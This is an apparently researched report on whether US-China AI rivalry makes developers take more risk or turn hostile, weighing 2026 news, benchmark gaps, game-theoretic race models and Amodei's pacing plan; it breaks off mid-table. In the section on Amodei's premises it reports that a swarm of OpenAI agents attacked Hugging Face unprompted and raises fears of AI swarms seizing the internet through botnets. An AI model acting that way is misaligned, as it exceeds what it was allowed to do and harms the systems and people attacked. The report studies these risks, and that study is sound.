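# Does geopolitical rivalry in AI raise risk-taking and hostility toward foreign developers?

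## The claim, the actors and the terms

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and people who run or study the industry disagree about how this competition affects AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, head of xAI, said they agreed. President Donald Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Business Day, *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks*, 2026).

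People on several sides of that exchange assume that rivalry between countries changes how developers behave. This assumption combines two causal claims, that rivalry raises risk-taking and that it raises hostility toward foreign developers. Evidence for one gives little support to the other.

### Two causal chains

Rivalry can increase risk-taking directly, through a company's own decisions, or indirectly, through government policy. Risk-taking here means developing or releasing a system with less testing, fewer safeguards or less delay than the developer would choose without a rival. In the direct case, managers see a foreign laboratory catching up, conclude that they may lose their place if they spend another month on tests, and release early. In the indirect case, officials see the same laboratory catching up, decide that rules would slow their own industry, and weaken or drop them, so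 the company can skip checks the law would otherwise have required. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, reasoned this way in July 2026, after the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released a strong model named Kimi K3. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, he argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

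Both routes assume that the company or government would have been more careful without the foreign rival, and nobody can observe that directly. A company that rushes a release because of a domestic competitor also takes a risk, but rivalry with China did not cause it.

The other chain runs from rivalry to hostility. Hostility here means that companies or officials treat a developer as an adversary because of its nationality, in words, rules or refusals to deal. Both governments have described the other country's AI as a threat. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on September 8, 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Five days later, according to Sowetan's *As world debates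 AI risks, China closes tech gap with US* (2026), China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could endanger the country's political security in the hands of "hostile forces". He named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of models that make it easier to find and exploit software flaws. Neither statement is strong evidence of hostility in this sense, because the American agencies were complaining about something they say Chinese companies did, and Chen was describing something the American models can probably do. Nationality may have made both complaints harsher without causing either.

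A person could also accept one chain and reject the other without contradiction. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei wants both slower progress at home and tighter limits on the sale of chips and chip-making equipment to China, which combines less risk-taking with more restriction of the foreign rival.

### Four kinds of competition

State rivalry is competition between governments for advantage in AI capability. Two neighboring towns are rivals in the same sense when each builds a bigger stadium to get ahead of the other.

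In commercial competition, companies of any nationality compete for customers, capital and staff. For example, two bakeries on one street might open earlier and earlier to catch the same commuters.

In ordinary security competition, states respond to a rival's power and conduct with arms, restrictions and suspicion, whether or not AI is involved. Similarly, a shopkeeper would bar a customer he had caught stealing even if he had no wish to outdo him at anything.

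In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Similarly, a homeowner might put up a camera against burglars, and a neighbor who notices that it also covers his garden might put up one of his own, leaving both feeling watched.

The dispute is over the race effect, the extra risk-taking or hostility that comes from wanting to be ahead of a rival in AI, beyond what the rival's conduct would cause anyway. This effect is hard to isolate because the leading firms of both countries take part in every kind of competition at once, which makes it hard to tell from an act, or from who did it, which kind of competition caused it.

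When an American developer tightens its defenses against distillation, it protects its revenue, because a cheap copy takes customers away. It also preserves the American lead, the distance in capability or time between the front-runner and the next competitor. If the accusations are true, the step also answers real misconduct, which any security-minded government would want answered. An observer cannot tell from the act alone which of these motives moved the company. Chinese officials may read it as another attempt to hold their country down, as they have read other proposals. Chinese state media called Amodei's plan a containment strategy, Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, and the state-backed Global Times saw a "Cold War" mentality in it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*.

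It is just as hard to tell why a company is moving fast. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Business Day notes that every new capability can help justify a funding round or a listing. A company may therefore rush a release to impress investors and cite China as the reason afterwards. Chinese companies face domestic pressures too. In The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea describes a brutal price war in a home market with more than 1,100 large language models.

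Commercial and military AI suppliers are also hard to separate, because a laboratory that sells chatbots to the public can supply the armed forces too. OpenAI removed the blanket ban on military use from its policies in January 2024. A 2021 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found that most suppliers of AI equipment to China's armed forces were private technology companies founded after 2010. A government that is suspicious of a foreign AI laboratory is therefore not obviously confusing commerce with war.

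### The actors

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three champions at the American frontier (the most capable models at a given time) and a changing group of dozens in China. The American companies that come up repeatedly are OpenAI (maker of GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Musk's xAI compete with them.

The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Many of their models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Their finances are quite different from those of the American leaders. For example, Z.ai was the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares, in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million, but its market value had reached $65 billion by mid-July 2026, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's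 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models.

Both governments act through several bodies with different aims. The US Department of Commerce houses CAISI and runs export controls, which limit the sale of technology abroad and, in AI, apply mainly to chips and chipmaking machines. The FBI and the intelligence agencies deal with theft and espionage. In China, the State Council, the country's cabinet, sets industrial plans. The Ministry of State Security warns of foreign threats, and the Foreign Ministry calls for cooperation but rejects attempts to curb Chinese technology.

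Nvidia, an American company, designs the processors that most developers want, and Huawei makes the leading Chinese alternative. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took Trump's side in September and has dismissed the risks of AI as overblown, as The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The American advantage is widest in computing power, where Kumari cites a White House figure of 74 percent of the world's total. The United States also leads in private investment, with $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese sum. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* adds that the comparison probably understates Chinese spending, much of which passes through state-backed funds.

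### A short chronology

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost less than comparable American ones, and American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value. In July, the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. The title is a clear example of the race narrative, the public claim, true or not, that two countries are racing to a decisive AI advantage.

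Chinese companies released several AI models in 2026. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared in June, while the Trump administration was still debating how to release two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) presents the two events as a collision. Kimi K3 followed in July under headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It ranked third in the world on one widely used index shortly after its release, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, as The Korea Times reports. The distillation accusations and the quarrel over slowing down also came in September. By late November the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Asian data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

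### How close the models stand

The most recent broad comparison comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into one score. In late November 2026, the best publicly available American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

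A difference of 18 points means little by itself, so evaluators often convert such gaps into time: how long ago did the best American model perform as well as the best Chinese model does now? CAISI (2026) did this for DeepSeek's V4 Pro with a method from educational testing, in which models take the place of students and tasks the place of exam questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

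p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

where θ_i is the ability of the model, δ_j is the difficulty of the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. CAISI fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, which works out at roughly twelve times the odds on a given task. V4 Pro's level was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

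Several other estimates are close to that figure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, although the data for that average run only to the end of 2025. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Barry in November, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cybersecurity alone.

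But other measures show almost no gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", as the top American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese lag at 3 percent, a record low, on a collection of tests called LiveBench. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. When strong models all score close to full marks, a real difference in ability shows up as only a few points. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 100 percent on one set of mathematics problems, but 44 and 78 percent on an unpublished software test. Companies can also prepare for public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail, and that this is standard across the industry, not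 peculiar to China. DeepSeek's self-reported results would put V4 Pro only about two months behind.

In October, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that private tests or tests with hidden answers made up 60 percent of the weight, which came close to a natural experiment on this point. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, grew from 3 points to 12, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. V4.1 Flash, which had almost matched the leader on LiveBench, scored 32 against the leader's 58. The new version also gave more weight to long practical tasks, so secrecy may not explain the whole change.

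Measuring the lag in months can mislead, because the same difference in ability amounts to fewer months when the American frontier is moving fast. CAISI also left out unreleased models on both sides. With those reservations, a lag of about half a year, perhaps somewhat more, seems the best estimate for late 2026. Claims of parity rely heavily on the easier or more public tests. Tom's Hardware projects that the lag could grow to nine months as limits on chips and distillation take effect.

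### Three positions

Nobody disputes that American models are ahead on the harder tests, but people disagree about what follows from a lead of that size. Some argue that rivalry makes AI less safe, because each side drops precautions for fear that the other will not wait. Others, including Amodei, argue that a lead over China makes room for safety, because a country that is well ahead can give up part of its lead to take precautions. A third group thinks the race is mostly commercial and the Chinese threat is exaggerated. Qian comes close to this view in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, arguing that American anxiety about China has more to do with psychology than capability.

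## The case that rivalry between states makes developers take more risk

People who think that rivalry makes AI more dangerous usually rely on three premises: safety work takes time, no authority can make both countries do it, and losing the race may look worse than risking a disaster. Several groups of researchers have built mathematical models of such races to help check which conclusions follow from which premises, though the models cannot show how governments actually behave.

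### The argument

In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage explains why safety takes time. Developers train their systems on more data than people can check, and they struggle to explain what happens inside the finished systems. A careful developer therefore has to test a great deal before a release, and a less careful competitor can use that time to get ahead. Brundage notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow for weaker safeguards if other companies weaken theirs. He adds that companies sometimes held finished models back for many months around 2023, whereas by 2025 outside testers had a few days to a few weeks. He concedes that part of the change may be due to companies having more practice at testing.

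These examples come from competition between companies, so they are evidence of commercial pressure, not of state rivalry. Brundage expects that as armed forces adopt AI, governments will face the same pressure, because a state that is much more careful than its rivals will fall behind.

A government can relieve the pressure within one country by imposing the same rules on all developers, but this is much harder between sovereign states, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They add that even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. For example, if ten laboratories can build a dangerous system and nine judge it too risky, the tenth may still release it.

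The idea that a state might rather risk disaster than lose goes back to the Cold War. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare it to the slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Even a fairly mild preference for winning can lead a government to accept such a risk. Suppose it values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 0.8 and a disaster at 0, so that, compared with winning, disaster is five times as bad as defeat. If it is otherwise certain to lose, it will gamble on safe victory as long as the risk of disaster is below 20 percent.

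Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a US race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, and advocates of racing assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that this could happen only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise keep up. But developers are also most likely to lose control during fast growth, and a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers too. A race adds to this danger by pushing developers to finish before they can adequately control the system. The argument applies only to a race for superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without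 joining one.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the argument into an early and simple model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

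score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins. For a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. Alternatively, it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That gives it the higher score and a payoff of about *s* − Δ. Cutting pays when

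s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

A leader that wants to stay ahead therefore cannot keep its safety above Δ/*e*. It has no reason to go lower, because it already wins and would only make a disaster more likely. Its safety level is

s = min(1, Δ/e)

which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues report. With a gap of 0.1, enmity changes the outcome as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Probability of disaster |
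|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

The size of the lead and each team's skill are the same in every row, so the leader takes more risk only because the other team cares more about losing.

These percentages are not forecasts. A gap of 0.1 means the leader's advantage equals what a team gains by giving up a tenth of its safety, and nobody knows how to convert China's lag of about half a year into that unit. The model can still indicate the direction of the effects, with more enmity making the leader less safe and a wider gap making it safer.

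In the model, hostility also increases risk-taking. If newspapers and officials persuade a country that a foreign victory would be intolerable, they raise its enmity and so increase the risk. In the two-team case, however, only the enmity of the team that is behind affects the result. American hostility toward Chinese laboratories would therefore not make an American team that was ahead less careful, unless it convinced people in China that losing would be intolerable.

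The other limit is that enmity measures stakes as well as dislike. A company that doesn't dislike its competitor but expects to go bankrupt if the competitor wins has high enmity in this sense, so the model would apply equally well to two laboratories in San Francisco.

### When it helps to know how strong the rival is

Armstrong and colleagues compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and µ, so a high µ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

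When *n* teams know nothing, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* times *e*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ/(en)

again with a maximum of 1. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

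| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell when a little less safety would win the race. The order of the other two columns depends on enmity. When rivals care less about losing, full openness can be safer than private knowledge, because a team that can see it is comfortably ahead stops worrying about losing.

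These are averages, and a particular discovery can raise or lower safety. In the top row, two ignorant teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. If they then learn that the gap between them is 0.8, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8, but if the gap is 0.1, the leader lowers its safety to 0.1. Learning of any gap below 0.5 reduces the leader's safety, and two random capabilities are that close three times out of four.

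More competitors also usually increase the risk. With µ at 1, enmity at 0.5 and every team fully informed, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

Sarah Kreps, in her own chapter of Kreps and colleagues, takes nearly the opposite view of secrecy. She thinks that the main danger is a long period in which states miscalculate because they are unsure what their rivals can do, and that faster and more open development might be safer. But she is writing about war between states, while Armstrong and colleagues model accidents by developers. Both could be right, since news that a rival is only weeks behind might reassure a general who had feared worse but alarm the head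 of a laboratory who thought she had a year's lead.

### Why regulation helps only part of the time

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* calculate their best move exactly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have earned others more. Some developers always follow safety rules, some never do, and some follow them in the first round and then repeat whatever their competitor did in the previous round.

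The race takes a fixed number of rounds. Developers earn a small benefit in each round and a large prize for finishing first. Safe developers lose some payoff every round and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones avoid this loss and move at a higher speed *v*. However, an unsafe developer loses everything with probability *p*, and it earns nothing in any round in which inspectors catch it.

One of their examples has a prize of 10,000, a race of 100 rounds and a speed of 1.5 for unsafe developers. The prize is then worth 100 per round, which dwarfs the ordinary benefit of 4. Leaving out the small amounts, the average earnings per round are:

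- Two safe developers share the prize and earn 50 each.
- Two unsafe developers share it but finish sooner, so they earn 75(1 − *p*) each.
- An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 150(1 − *p*), and the safe one earns almost nothing.

Developers as a group do better with safety when 50 is more than 75(1 − *p*), which is true when the probability of disaster is above one third. For any speed, the threshold is

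p > 1 − 1/v

But this does not mean that safety will spread. A strategy tends to spread when it earns more against an even mixture of both types. Safe developers get 50 from one kind of meeting and nothing from the other, while unsafe developers get 150(1 − *p*) and 75(1 − *p*). Safety therefore wins only when 50 is more than 225(1 − *p*), or when the probability of disaster is above 0.78. The general form is

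p > 1 − 1/(3v)

When the probability that an accident ruins an unsafe developer is between 0.33 and 0.78, all developers would be better off safe, but unsafe behavior takes over. At a probability of 0.6, for example, two safe developers earn 50 each and two unsafe ones earn only 30 each, but an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 60. Regulation helps in this range. Above 0.78, developers are safe without regulation because unsafe behavior is too likely to ruin them. Below 0.33, a safety rule harms developers more by slowing them down than it helps them by preventing accidents.

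Han and colleagues call that lowest range an "innovation zone", which seems too favorable a name for a probability of disaster of up to one in three. The label follows from their measure of welfare, which is the players' average earnings. A developer may reasonably accept a 30 percent chance of ruining itself. But if the accident also hurt people who had no share in the prize, a government would want to intervene at a much lower probability.

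State rivalry matters most in the middle range. A national regulator can inspect its own developers but not foreign ones. If it makes the home developer safe while the foreign one stays unsafe, the home developer earns almost nothing and the foreign developer's risk of disaster remains. In this range, a government therefore has good reason to want rules that cover both countries and to hesitate to regulate only its own developers.

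The results also depend on how long the race is. In a very long race, everyday earnings matter more than the prize, and safe strategies win without intervention. Developers can even be more cautious than is good for them, and in some of these cases Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk. More competitors widen the range of conditions in which developers would gain from safety but do not choose it.

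### How safer technology can lead to bolder behavior

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* that making safety easier sometimes backfires, even though it seems an obvious remedy if races make developers skimp on safety.

In their model, two states compete to deploy a risky technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which may rise by chance over time. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 can use the technology without risk. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is enmity. If there is a disaster, both states get −1. Enmity is below 1, so both would rather lose than see a disaster.

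In one modeled case, one state is ahead and enmity is 0.3. When the most powerful version carries a disaster risk of more than about 20 percent, both states can settle on waiting, and if the one behind catches up, they use only the weaker version. If engineers reduce that risk below about 17 percent, both states deploy the powerful version immediately. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements do reduce the danger, because the states are already acting as boldly as they can.

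Enmity between states never lowers the total risk and often raises it. But safety research is more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between bitter ones. Very hostile states deploy the dangerous version early in any case, so better safety knowledge is less likely to lead them to take more risk.

Stafford and colleagues also disagree with *Racing to the Precipice* about close races. In the older model with full information, a tie is the worst case because any enmity drives safety to zero. In theirs, a tie can be safer than a gap. A state that is somewhat behind will gamble immediately on technology that might just work if it hates the thought of losing. If that state catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it becomes more careful. But when enmity is only moderate, or the trailing state's technology is too weak to win, catching up adds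 to the danger.

The models differ in how they treat time. Armstrong and colleagues fix each team's capability and let the teams choose once, so a trailing team can only cut corners or lose. In the later model, it can also wait and hope to learn. It is hard to say which model better fits China's position. A lag of about half a year suggests that China could plausibly catch up, but the argument also depends on how badly each government thinks it would suffer by losing, which neither paper measures.

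Stafford and colleagues marked their paper as preliminary. They also generally report the safest outcome the two states could settle on, and real governments may not reach it.

### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Inspections that prove the other side is holding back can be enough to stop the race in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma that proof would only make racing more attractive.

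*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can produce either situation. Two states choose between racing and pausing. A safe win is worth 1, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster, a figure based on expert surveys. The loss from a disaster, *C*, can exceed the value of winning.

A simplified version shows how this cost changes the game. Suppose the two states are equally capable, a racer always beats a state that pauses, and the loser gets nothing. Two states that pause each have an even chance of winning safely. Each state's expected payoff is then:

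| Situation | Disaster costs 1 | Disaster costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −0.15 | −0.60 |

If a disaster is as bad as victory is good, a state does better by racing than by pausing when its rival pauses (a payoff of 0.70 rather than 0.50), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a disaster is four times as bad, the state does better by pausing when its rival pauses (0.50 rather than 0.25), but it still races if its rival does, so the game is a trust dilemma. The game changes from one to the other when a disaster is about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good.

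The full model also allows unequal states and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. If a disaster would be harmful enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other. If a disaster would do little harm and the states are nearly level, both race. In a third case, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

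*Racing to the Precipice* already covers preferences in which a disaster costs more than winning is worth, as a change of scale shows, although Roussel and colleagues present them as a departure from earlier work. If the winner takes everything and a disaster costs four times the prize, the distance from victory to defeat is a fifth of the distance from victory to disaster, so enmity is 0.2. A government's enmity can therefore fall because it becomes more afraid of AI, even if its opinion of its rival doesn't improve. The 2026 model is new in giving states only two policies to choose from. In the earlier model, a team could always reduce safety a little further, but here a state has to go from no risk to a 15 percent risk, and it may decide that the increase is too large.

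The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. This does not affect the algebra, but it is a reason to check the inputs carefully. In the simplified version of the model, if racing carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, the harm from a disaster would have to be nine times the value of the prize before a state preferred to pause alongside its rival.

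The think tank RAND published its own model in 2025, *A prisoner's dilemma in the race to artificial general intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. According to Roussel and colleagues, it covers both kinds of dilemma and accounts for the returns states earn before the race ends, as well as their beliefs about costs and about when AGI will arrive. These early returns make the choice less stark, since a state that invests in AI gains something even if it comes second.

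### Does the winner take everything?

In every model, the winner gets something the loser badly wants, and the danger falls as that prize gets smaller. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader can be completely safe when enmity is no greater than its lead over its nearest rival. Han and colleagues find that safe developers do well when everyday earnings outweigh the final prize.

It is far from certain that one country would win everything. Katzke and Futerman say a decisive military advantage would require a sudden leap in AI ability and a way around nuclear deterrence. If AI spread gradually through economies, as electricity did, other states could roughly keep up. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even very advanced AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power, partly because nobody could test such an attack in advance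 and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons.

But governments act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same volume when discussing attacks on AI projects. This applies equally to safety. If American and Chinese leaders wrongly believe that the winner takes everything, they will accept the same risks as if it were true. The race narrative could therefore raise risk-taking by making second place look worthless, even if the technology doesn't change.

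### Who suffers from an accident?

In these models, the prospect of a disaster that harms everyone can make teams less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster is equally bad for all teams, so a team that stays behind is not protected from the leader's mistakes. It therefore has less reason to avoid taking risks with its own system to catch up.

Changing one assumption shows how much this matters. Suppose that a failed AI harms only its maker, and that the other team ends up just as it would after an ordinary defeat, with 1 − *e*. Cutting corners then pays only if *s* − Δ is more than 1 − *e*, so the leader's safety level becomes

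s = min(1, 1 − e + Δ)

With a gap of 0.1, the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 10 percent when enmity is 0.2, and from 80 to 40 percent when enmity is 0.5. Rivalry still makes the leader less safe, but by much less, because the team behind now has a safe position.

The other models are less sensitive to who bears the harm from an accident. Han and colleagues first assume that an accident harms only the competitor that causes it, and they get the same thresholds for short races when they spread the harm among the competitors. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results also hold when the harm is private, although a state then loses one reason to rush, which is to finish before its rival causes an accident.

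A company that releases a faulty chatbot mostly harms its own customers and reputation. A system that escapes control or helps someone make a biological weapon could hurt people in every country. The models give most reason to fear a race for the second kind of system, but most of the corner-cutting that Brundage describes involves the first.

### Are a state and its companies one actor?

Treating each country as a single player is convenient but obscures the difference between state rivalry and commercial competition. For simplicity, Brundage explicitly assumes that companies will generally cooperate with their governments.

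*Racing to the Precipice* can, with a small extension, cover several teams with different levels of enmity. The leader has to discourage every competitor from cutting corners to overtake it, so its safety can be no higher than the lowest value of Δ/*e* among them, where Δ is the competitor's gap behind the leader and *e* is its enmity. Suppose an American leader has a domestic competitor with a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.2, which limits the leader's safety to 0.5. A Chinese competitor with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 would limit it to 0.6. The domestic competitor sets the lower limit, so the leader would take the same risks if China had no AI industry.

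If the Chinese competitor's enmity is 1, the limit it sets is 0.3, and in this example the race raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 70 percent. A foreign rival that is further behind can still make the leader less safe, but only if it cares much more about losing than a local rival does.

This calculation leaves out governments. A government could require the leading American developer and its domestic competitor to be safer than either would choose to be, which would remove the danger from commercial competition. If officials give up such rules because they fear China, rivalry adds to the risk even when the Chinese developer is too far behind to affect any company's decisions. None of these models includes a government that regulates companies at home while competing with another government abroad, so they cannot measure that effect.

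## The case that keeping a lead over China makes safety affordable

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading team can take more precautions and still win when it is further ahead. Some people who want the United States to stay ahead of China reason in the same way. They argue that a country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to make its systems safe, an option that a country level with its rival doesn't have. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that with a two-year lead the United States could slow down at the most dangerous stage and put more work into safety, but that a two-month lead would leave no margin for this. He therefore thought that protecting AI companies from Chinese spies would also make AI safer.

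### Amodei's plan and its premises

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that companies improve their models more slowly. Training would continue, but developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His argument has six main premises:

- AI has improved much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement.
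- Stronger systems with the same faults could do enormous damage. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.
- Extra time would now be useful. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Today, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.
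- Authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.
- The United States can protect its lead. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei wants it to withhold advanced chips from China, stop smugglers and prevent unauthorized distillation.
- Democracies can slow down together, but only as far as their lead allows, a limit that Kumari says he acknowledges.

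He sets out three steps, which can overlap. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments help, because some of these agreements could otherwise be illegal. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

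In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added proposals for American law, including a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. Amodei wants 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has begun with 14 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but he thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That lead is too short to give him all the time he wants unless it grows or China slows down too. The plan therefore depends on the limits on chips and distillation. Anthropic thinks closing the loopholes in both could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, enough for a one-year delay.

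### Spending a lead of six months

Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and Chinese developers work at the same speed whatever the Americans do. If the Americans stop improving their models for two months to work on safety, they still have a four-month lead. If they stop for eight months, the Chinese developers catch up after six and end up two months ahead. During those last two months, Chinese developers have the most capable system in the world, and American precautions do little to make it safer. Amodei's rule would allow the two-month delay but not the eight-month one.

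But China might not keep going at the same speed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. If Chinese developers lose a share *k* of their speed while the Americans wait, a delay of *D* months turns a lead of *L* months into

L − D(1 − k)

With a lead of six months, the results are:

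| Speed that China loses | After a two-month delay | After an eight-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | US 4 months ahead | US 2 months behind |
| 25% | US 4.5 months ahead | Level |
| 50% | US 5 months ahead | US 2 months ahead |

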